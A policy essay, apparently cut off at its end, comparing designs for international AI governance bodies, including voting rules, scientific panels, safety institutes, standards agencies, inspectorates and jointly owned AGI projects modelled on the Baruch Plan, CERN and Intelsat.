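Suppose the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and France set up an AI body and have to choose a voting rule. The population shares below come from the UN's 2024 estimates. The compute shares are the scientific panel's figures for the largest AI clusters, of which all countries other than the United States and China together hold 10%.

| | One state, one vote | By population | By compute |
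|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 of 6 | 39% | Part of the 10% |
| China | 1 of 6 | 38% | 15% |
| United States | 1 of 6 | 9% | 75% |
| Nigeria | 1 of 6 | 6% | Part of the 10% |
| Brazil | 1 of 6 | 6% | Part of the 10% |
| France | 1 of 6 | 2% | Part of the 10% |

Three imaginary proposals, each needing a simple majority, give these results.

| Proposal | By state | By population | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|
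| Pause the largest training runs (only the United States against) | Passes, 5 to 1 | Passes with 91% | Fails with at most 25% |
| Make developers provide cheap access everywhere (United States and China against) | Passes, 4 to 2 | Passes with 53% | Fails with at most 10% |
| Adopt standards written by China and India (the other four against) | Fails, 2 to 4 | Passes with 77% | Fails with at most 25% |

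Under the compute rule, the United States decides everything alone, and China's 15% of the votes can't change the outcome. Under the population rule, India and China can pass anything they agree on. If the body required two thirds of the population instead, each of them would have a veto. If each country has one vote, a proposal needs the support of four countries to pass.

Giving each state one vote protects small peoples from large neighbours and treats governments as equals, as international law already does. But it gives a French citizen about 22 times the weight of an Indian citizen. Weighting votes by population treats individuals as equals, but governments would still cast the votes, and China's 1.4 billion people did not elect theirs.

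Weighting votes by compute gives the most say to the countries that understand the technology and would have to carry out the decisions. Financial institutions that weight votes by money use a similar defence. But a country's share of the world's chips is a poor measure of how much its people would suffer in a catastrophe. The rule is especially perverse for a body meant to restrain AI, because it gives the most votes to the countries with the most AI to restrain and rewards building more data centres.

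Equal votes have a related problem when some members have much more at stake than others. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, law made by equal votes despite unequal stakes would be illegitimate. He thinks agreements between states are less prone to this problem because each state can choose whether to enter them. That favours negotiating the largest decisions rather than voting on them, although any state could then stay out.

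A double majority is a reasonable compromise for ordinary decisions. The European Union often requires the support of 55% of its member states, representing 65% of its population. By that rule the pause would pass and the other two proposals would fail. But the United States would probably reject a body that could pause its laboratories over its objection, and a pause without it would leave most of the compute running. Members could instead vote on whether to publish a finding or open an inspection, with the accused state excluded. Under the OECD's convention against bribery, according to IPS Journal, members adopt country assessments by "consensus minus one", so that a government cannot block criticism of itself.

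### What standing companies should have

Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", where "alone" leaves open how much say the labs would keep.

Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, asks whether bodies run by governments and bodies run by private groups need to meet different standards of legitimacy. In his framework, this depends on which communities have to accept an institution's authority and on the wider norms of the time. For an AI body, those communities include companies, since inspectors will struggle without their cooperation. They also include the public and governments outside the leading AI countries, who would have good reason to distrust a regulator that the regulated firms helped to run.

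The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber, lets companies take part without controlling the outcome. It divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers with a third of the votes each. An AI body could use a similar arrangement for technical standards such as the format of incident reports. For limits on training, companies should have the same rights as any regulated party to see the case against them, answer it and appeal. They should also be required to supply evidence. Buchanan and Keohane's used-car argument applies to a developer at least as well as to an institution, because the developer knows far more about its model than anyone who has to decide whether to trust it.

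## Bodies that assess risks, set standards and inspect

How much say companies and small states should have in an AI organisation depends partly on what it does. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs for international bodies, from supporting safety research to controlling chips, and groups them into four designs. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and might check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and widen access to it. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work.

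*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, covers 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models. The table matches them to the four designs.

| Model in *International AI Institutions* | Closest design in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Building political consensus and norms | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part |
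| Coordinating policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project |
| Distributing benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative |

This section covers bodies that assess risks, set standards or inspect. The next covers joint research and shared ownership, and the one after it covers treaties that would limit or halt development.

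### The scientific panel

Most proposals for a scientific panel copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its member governments nominate scientists, who assess the published research. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives and scientists then go through the report's summary line by line and approve it by consensus. A government can propose changes to the summary, but they have to be consistent with the scientific report.

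A government that has approved every line finds it awkward to dispute the summary later. But line-by-line approval is slow and involves a good deal of bargaining over words. The consistency rule is also better at preventing false statements than at preventing the removal of true ones, because deleting a sentence doesn't contradict the underlying report.

Governments approve the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but not the text of its reports. The General Assembly resolution that founded the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and the United States, China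 and Germany have two members each.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but appointing the members was more contentious. Secretary-General António Guterres said he had selected the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint them, and their terms run until 11 February 2029, as Minkara notes. An American official complained that the selection had not been transparent and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

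The panel has no authority over AI, so no one could cede any to it. The complaint about how members were selected is stronger, because the resolution required the Secretary-General to recommend only as many people as there were seats. Governments could propose people, but the Assembly did not choose between competing candidates.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that its members first met in person in Madrid in April and published their findings on 1 July, less than five months after their terms began. They could move quickly partly because no government had to approve the wording and no member had to endorse every point. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Policymakers need evidence to act, but they may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

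The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments, and found that people rarely measure whether they work. It also concluded that evaluators should test a whole system as people use it, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone. The panel had little evidence on some of the most important questions. For example, studies show that AI is making biological weapons easier for non-experts to develop, but the panel could not say how large the risk is. Its mandate excludes military AI.

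The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report still did not establish the panel's independence.

### The Global Dialogue

Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. It meets for up to two days a year and is also open to companies, researchers and campaign groups. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 country delegations and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service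 (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Even on the lower count, most of the 118 countries missing from earlier discussions of AI governance must have attended.

They came for different reasons. According to Tanner and colleagues, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The incentive for a poorer country to take part is therefore the prospect of practical help and a share in setting the agenda. The United States needs these less, and it sent a White House adviser rather than a minister.

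The Dialogue's second session will be in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, which are the closest thing to a decision that the Dialogue's mandate allows. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel members' terms run until 2029, but the Dialogue has no session scheduled after May 2027.

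### Is a panel too slow?

An annual report goes out of date quickly if the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months. After a year, a measurement would be too low by a factor of 3.3 to 8. With updates every six months, the factor would be 1.8 to 2.8.

The panel can issue briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports and has planned several. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that each working group publish a semi-annual report and an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent subjects. Drafts would become public as soon as the working group approved them. An older proposal by Kemp and others combined a full assessment every three years with quick reports on special issues.

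Faster publication does not help if the evidence is missing. Roberts, cited in the literature review, points out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, so governments were formalising existing work. Bak-Coleman and others add that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, whereas researchers studying digital technology often cannot get the data they need. The UN panel can only synthesise existing research and cannot compel companies to supply more.

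Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory that would collect facts as well as reviewing papers. It would keep a database of incidents in a standard format and a register of the most important AI systems. This would meet the objection only if companies reported to it, and companies report reliably when a national regulator requires them to. A panel without the power to require reports will mostly learn about frontier models after their developers do, but it is still worth having because it is cheap and lets a government with few experts of its own check what developers claim.

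### The network of AI safety institutes

Government testing institutes can have more direct access to models. The UN panel lists an AI Safety Institutes Network among the existing forums for governments and experts, though it considers all of these forums partial and ad hoc. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

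A network of this kind could develop tests that several countries trust, so that developers do not face a different set in each country. Members without a large AI company could learn to evaluate the models their citizens use. The UN panel finds that even many rich countries lack this expertise.

But the institutes depend on access that others control. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and does not directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether that access would be connected to the center's evaluations. An institute in another country is in an even weaker position because it needs the cooperation of a foreign company and perhaps of that company's government.

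Institutes can share methods more easily than models, because they can publish how they test for a dangerous ability without revealing which model has it. At a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants wanted more independent evaluators outside the institutes, and several favoured continuous testing because models change after release.

### The standards agency: aviation

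Testing shows what a model can do, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Ho and colleagues describe three levels of checking that a standards body could use. The lightest is self-reporting by countries, as under the Paris climate agreement. The next is a review of whether a country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. The most intrusive is on-site inspection.

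Governments agree on common standards for civil aviation through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Each country then writes the standards into its own law and applies them to its own airlines. ICAO audits the countries, so it has to judge about 190 national systems of oversight instead of every aircraft in the world. Countries have an incentive to meet the standards because other governments can close their airspace to flights from a country that falls short. A country with poor oversight could lose its air links even if nobody has proved that a particular aircraft was unsafe.

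An AI body on this model would spare national regulators from working out safety rules alone. It could also make trade easier, since developers may hesitate to export to countries whose rules conflict. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, much as they restrict flights.

The main objection is that international bodies set standards slowly, while a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a threshold based on computation could be out of date before negotiators agreed on it.

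Ho and colleagues reply that the body could work with faster expert groups, and that a few frontier states could deal with urgent risks first. There is some evidence that experts can agree more easily than governments. In a study that the literature review cites, von Ingersleben found that American and Chinese specialists readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. So governments could settle the general duties in a treaty and leave test methods and thresholds to a technical committee that revises them every few months. Because this would give the committee real power, governments would have to decide in advance how far it could tighten a rule without their consent.

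Deciding the scope of such a body is also difficult. Billions of people already use AI, and a body that tried to set standards for all of it would never finish. Ho and colleagues propose limiting the body's scope to advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but they admit that it is hard to define which systems qualify and that the boundary keeps changing.

### The standards agency: money laundering

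The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Like ICAO, it checks countries rather than individual companies, but it uses peer review, in which experts from other countries assess a country's laws and practice. It then publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses.

Banks elsewhere take a listing as a warning that dealing with the country is risky. They may ask for more paperwork, charge more or stop doing business there, and none of this requires the country's consent. Many states that are not full members adopt the standards anyway because, according to Ho and colleagues, they see it as in their own interest.

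This is attractive for AI because a small group of governments could start without waiting for everyone to join. For example, ten governments could agree on how a national regulator should supervise frontier developers, review one another and publish the results. Insurers, cloud companies and large customers could then treat models from a badly rated country with more caution.

Countries outside the group could reasonably object that they had no part in writing the rules. Letting any country that meets the standard become a reviewer would answer much of that objection. A small group can also list its rivals and spare its friends, which would be easier to spot if it published the reasons for each rating. Neither change would make a listing effective against a country whose AI is in high demand, because a hospital may have no good substitute for the best diagnostic model, whereas a bank can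 usually replace a customer in a listed country.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed turning such ratings into trade rules. According to the summary in the literature review, an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, which means countries or other territories with their own laws. The scheme would work like this:

1. The organisation sets standards for how a jurisdiction should oversee AI.
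2. Each jurisdiction creates its own regulator to supervise developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the jurisdiction meets the standards and certifies it if it does.
4. Certified jurisdictions impose trade barriers on those without a certificate.
5. The barriers also apply to a jurisdiction that uses AI from an uncertified one in its supply chains.

The fifth step extends the pressure to companies in third countries. Suppose country C has good rules, but its carmakers design their cars with AI from uncertified country B. They would have trouble selling those cars in certified country A, so they would have a reason to stop using B's software.

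National regulators would do the detailed work instead of foreign inspectors, which Trager and colleagues think would better protect companies' secrets. If a government lacked the capacity to monitor developers, the organisation could monitor them on its behalf.

The trade penalty matters more to countries that sell more of their AI abroad. Suppose meeting the standard costs 15 and certified countries make up half of the foreign market. Country X's developers earn 20 at home and 80 abroad, so X would lose 40 by staying out, and it joins. Country Y's developers earn 90 at home and 10 abroad, so Y would lose only 5. Even if every foreign market were closed to it, Y would lose 10, which is still less than the cost of complying. The United States and China have large home markets, so they are probably more like Y than most countries are.

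Trade barriers have two other weaknesses, which are harder to measure. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator, but they cannot easily tell which AI model helped to design a car, especially if the designers downloaded the model's weights. Trade barriers also have little effect on systems that a government builds for its own army.

Certification also requires members to trust one another's regulators. This is reasonable to ask of Canada and Japan, but the United States and China probably would not accept each other's regulators' assurances that a domestic laboratory had stopped training. An agreement between the two on restraint would need inspectors who could check for themselves.

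### The inspectorate

Many writers have called for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they would give it very different powers. Chesterman's version would write safety standards, help trace who was responsible for an AI system that had gone out of control, and warn governments of emergencies. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment. Guest would have inspectors verify training through site visits and mechanisms built into chips. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a watchdog that could intercept and halt unlawful projects. In extreme cases, Nindler's agency could call on the Security Council's power to authorise force.

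Turchin and others proposed the strongest version of such a body, a UN-backed agency that they described as functionally equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI.

The best reason for either of the two leading states to accept inspectors is that the other would have to accept them too. Other countries would need a different incentive, and Ho and colleagues suggest making access to computing power or advanced models conditional on taking part.

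Apart from the technical problems of verification, the most serious objection is that inspectors could pass secrets to a rival. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for biological weapons. They think strict information security and automated monitoring could reduce the risk of leaks, since software could check a training run and report only whether it complied. Each side would then have to trust the software. That may be easier than trusting the other side's officials, but only if both sides could examine the software.

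A better answer to the objection about concentrated power is to give the agency less power. Chesterman would confine his agency to a limited set of norms and make enforcement gradual, with a board of governors overseeing it throughout the year. Gutierrez proposed a body that could issue "red notice" alerts about dangerous AI, and an arbitration board where governments and developers could contest them. Such an inspectorate could still find and publicise violations. Governments would keep the power to decide whether to shut a laboratory down, so a government determined to protect its own laboratory could refuse.

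### One organisation or several?

A single organisation could assess risks, write standards and carry out inspections. *International AI Institutions* leaves open whether states should centralise these tasks or let one body coordinate many others. It also notes that states have recently preferred to extend existing rules and adapt existing bodies rather than create new ones, which favours having several bodies over a single one.

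The best argument for several bodies is that the tasks suit different members. A scientific panel gains credibility from having members from every region. An inspectorate for frontier training needs the few countries where that training takes place, and it can start without the rest. If both belonged to one organisation, either the panel would lose most of its members or the inspectorate would have to wait for all of them to join.

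Keeping these bodies separate also protects the evidence. Scientists would come under great pressure over every sentence if their findings triggered sanctions, and the UN panel's co-chairs already think that even recommending policies would politicise their work. Separation also means that a government that leaves or paralyses one body does not stop the others. For example, the US government could reject the UN panel's authority while an American center continued to test models.

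The drawbacks were visible in the summer of 2026. Within about six weeks, officials could attend a G7 summit, the UN Dialogue, two other UN gatherings in Geneva and China's conference in Shanghai. In July the International Telecommunication Union also helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission, with roughly 44 members, including heads of state and company executives. Only large foreign ministries can send someone to everything, so small ones have to choose. Governments can also favor the forum with the weakest requirements. Participants in the July meeting warned that if countries define incidents differently, nobody will be able to compare their counts.

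One speaker there thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks. That could work for incident reports and testing methods, where everyone gains from using the same format. It is less convincing for standards that cost money to meet, because the UN cannot stop a government from choosing the weakest. It would be dangerous for inspections, because if two inspectorates set different limits on the same training run, the developer would prefer the more lenient one and the developer's government would have an excuse to agree. Several bodies can share the work of studying and testing frontier AI, but each limit on training needs a single inspectorate whose findings all the parties have agreed to accept.

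## Bodies that would build or own advanced AI jointly

Inspectors have a simpler job if only an international body may own what they are looking for. The United States proposed such a body for atomic energy in 1946, and several proposals for AI take the same approach.

### The Baruch Plan

The proposal began as a report overseen by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants run by national governments, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make it for bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own every plant capable of making bomb material. Governments could still do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive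 isotopes in hospitals. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

The Authority would spread its plants over several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, it would alarm the other governments, which would have plants of their own to fall back on. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency instead of immediate punishment, and so depended on American and Soviet cooperation.

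Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, wanted punishment as well. He told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls. In his version, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a state that broke the agreement. He also set out an order of steps:

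1. States would agree on the treaty, and the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium.
2. The Authority would take control of mines and plants, and the penalties would come into force.
3. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had (about nine at the time) and hand over what it knew.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb first and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. The commission endorsed the American approach in December by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

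People still disagree about why the plan failed. Acheson blamed the veto clause. He thought it gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse and added nothing, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the Council's rules were. The order of steps was a more serious obstacle, because Soviet leaders would have had to open their mines and plants to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs, and then trust it to give them up. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, blames governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), suggests that better terms would not have helped, because Stalin was determined to have his own bomb.

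Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government can endorse international control because it expects the other side to refuse, so it is hard to tell from public statements alone whether today's leaders would accept joint ownership of AI.

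The last step would be even harder for AI, because a government could hand over a model's weights and keep a copy, which it can't do with a bomb.

### CERN

Joint ownership has worked where members had less to lose. Twelve European states signed the convention establishing CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income. At the start, Britain and France each paid 23.84% of the budget and Greece paid 0.97%, but each country had one vote on the governing council. The convention bars work "for military requirements" and requires CERN to publish its results. CERN later let anyone use the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented, without paying royalties.

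CERN let European countries share the cost of the largest accelerators, which none of them wanted to pay for alone. No company was building them, because nobody could sell what they produced. The discoveries also had little military use. Even so, CERN's openness had limits, and in 2024 the organization ended its cooperation agreement with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine.

### Intelsat

Intelsat is a closer precedent for AI because communications satellites were commercially and strategically valuable. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes its history in detail. In the early 1960s the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to keep AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a satellite monopoly that served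 only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other nations.

The United States negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia and left out the UN, where it expected demands for one vote per country. They signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the American law. Members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. That gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so at least one European government had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, decisions on matters such as budgets and launches needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

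COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in April 1965, and Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by the moon landing in 1969.

American allies accepted these terms partly because the agreements were temporary. Permanent ones took effect in 1973, capping the US share at 40% and moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over several years. Intelsat also lost its near-monopoly. In the 1970s the United States would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only for experimental use, which helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket. Competing satellites and fibre-optic cables followed, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

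### Five designs for AI

Advocates of a "CERN for AI" mean at least two different things. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would support safety research and would not compete with AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2024 that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian effort to build advanced AI. Others have used the name for different kinds of projects. In February 2025 the European Commission compared its plan for large publicly supported data centres, which was meant to help Europe compete, to a CERN for AI.

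Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go further than Brundage. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to train AI above a limit on computation, and members would ban such training everywhere else. They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so the monopoly would begin far below today's frontier. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones and would build stronger ones only after proving that they were safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop and wait for a research breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) restates the proposal and adds the job of preventing illegal development by others.

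Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. China would not be a founder but could buy in later. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

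The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative called Open Global Investment (2025). Companies would keep developing AGI, but people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. In one version, several companies compete. In the other, governments help a single company pull ahead, for instance by restricting its rivals' access to chips, and it buys up competitors. Bostrom presents the idea as close to what already exists and doesn't claim much confidence that it is best.

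| Proposal | Who owns it | Who votes | Who benefits | What happens to rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (safety research) | Member states | Member states | Anyone who can use the published results | They continue, and lend it their models |
| CERN for AI (frontier building) | Countries and companies that join | Depends on the version | Members, and others if they share the results | Some merge into it; others may continue |
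| Multinational AGI Consortium | Signatory states | Not specified | All signatories | Illegal above the computation limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | Investors, with 52% for the United States | Governments, by share of ownership | Investors, and countries that keep to its rules | Members stop theirs; countries that refuse lose AI-related trade |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, some with many votes per share | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | They compete, or one company absorbs or outpaces them |

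### Who would hold the power

A joint project can keep one country from controlling AGI, but it may also create a monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a partnership between companies and a US-led alliance, acknowledges that its plan could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The danger would depend on how far ahead that project got. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) say one possible outcome is that very little changes because competitors soon catch up.

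Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is safer than one democracy because each member will fear losing its independence and demand checks on the others. But the voting rules in its plan for such a coalition may not provide those checks. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote. If companies bought all of it and only governments' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The plan therefore also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, but its attached draft treaty omits this condition.

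Renegotiation may not help either. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so it was reasonable for Europe to accept poor terms for a few years. Forethought's draft would postpone permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. By then the leading member might be so strong that the others would have nothing to bargain with.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule at all, which is a large omission for an institution with a worldwide monopoly.

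Bostrom compares his model with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Stock ownership worldwide is somewhat less unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Votes could be much more concentrated than ownership, though, because some founders' shares in his example carry 1,000 votes each. If one share in a thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the founders' shares would hold about half the votes.

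In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that the paper treats AGI as a problem of distributing wealth when the greater danger is unchecked power. Another asked what would stop a company from using AGI to take over the world. Bostrom replied that a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and the host government, whereas a government project would need only the government's. The second approval is a safeguard when the two disagree, but not if the government controls the company or the company becomes powerful enough to ignore the government.

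A third commenter thought no foreign government could rely on American promises. Bostrom pointed out that investors still lend to the US government for 30 years at interest rates that are not unusually high. But repaying a loan is much easier than not interfering with a company whose product could decide a war. Under the US directive of June 2026, foreign shareholders in Anthropic would have kept their shares and votes but lost the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

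### Keeping the weights safe

CERN's openness would be dangerous in a project building frontier models, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want one of the most secure facilities on Earth, cut off from the internet and perhaps located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Work would be compartmentalized, and staff would face prison for leaks and could not take similar jobs afterwards. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example because Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

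A single site is easier to guard than several companies, but a thief who got in could take everything. Wider membership adds to the risk because more governments will want to send staff. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban and benefit from the research while only a few took part in the most sensitive work. This is sensible, but most members would have to trust work they could not see.

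Forethought worries most about the largest member stealing the model weights. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The encryption protects the weights well in storage, but chips have to use the decrypted weights to run the model, and a government that controls a data centre might copy them or disable the shutdown mechanism.

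The safety-research version has a smaller form of this problem, because outside researchers need access to companies' models. They could work on the developers' computers, but the developers could then limit what they examine. Open Global Investment leaves security to companies and the host government, and the government could require checks on staff.

### Why the leading companies would join

Governments had a stronger position in satellites than they have in AI. Forethought notes that the US government had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled the rockets. Companies, by contrast, own almost all the advanced AI chips, and a rival public laboratory would have to spend heavily to catch up. Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, while CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss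 francs.

Forethought would therefore hire the leading companies and pay for training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Its allies could offer chips and researchers, or threaten to withhold them. The US-led partnership would also use chips as leverage. It would first give itself priority for the most advanced chips and might eventually become their only buyer. Companies would have little choice but to join, which is plausible only if the US government is willing to override some of the country's most valuable firms.

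Bostrom avoids this difficulty by leaving the companies in place, but critics object to how much their owners would gain. One commenter, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic for fear of adding to the risk, said the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and investors who, in his view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rate stayed well short of confiscation. Such a tax would reduce the windfall but not the founders' voting power, which matters more than the money if AGI is as powerful as both sides assume.

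A safety laboratory needs much less from companies, which would have to share some models and spare some experts. Losing those experts could weaken the companies' own safety work.

### Would a joint project slow the race?

A project that absorbed every serious developer would end the race among them and could slow down without being overtaken. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a critical stage could be hugely valuable. It concedes that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this in exchange for more control. That trade makes sense only if the project actually pauses. But its majority owner would have spent vast sums on staying ahead and would have the most to gain from continuing.

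China's likely response makes the bargain riskier. Under the Intelsat plan, China would face a group of American allies with a far larger AI project and a threat to cut it off from AI-related trade if it kept training frontier models of its own. Chinese leaders could accept a minority share, but they seem more likely to refuse, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan in 1946. Including China as a founder would reduce this danger but make agreement much harder. Forethought doesn't propose this because it presumes the United States would refuse.

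Shared ownership could make countries less afraid of losing a race to advanced AI. Suppose an American and a Chinese company are racing for a prize worth 100, and investors in each country own 20% of the other's company. The winning country gets 80 and the losing country gets 20, so the gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 60. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers generally take fewer risks when they lose less if a rival wins. But shares don't protect a country from military defeat, and Bostrom admits that current investment is far too small to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

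Joint safety research is least likely to provoke anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it might succeed even if plans for a monopoly meet the same obstacles as earlier efforts to control atomic energy, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A joint safety laboratory could be worth having on those grounds alone, although companies would still be racing. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safety research could also make existing models more powerful, and the laboratory would have to withhold any results that could do so.

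Commenters also asked Bostrom whether his model would make it harder to stop AI development if the world needed to. He agreed that anyone who wants a complete halt should choose something else, but thought it more likely that researchers would make AI safe than that governments would shut it down. He intends the model for the period before superintelligence, but it could be hard to end. If pension funds and governments everywhere owned shares in AGI companies, a treaty that halted training would wipe out part of their savings, and they would have the motive and the votes to oppose it.

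## Treaties that would limit or halt development

Governments could also forbid dangerous AI development, or slow it down, without owning any of it. People call most such proposals a "pause", but they take four forms:

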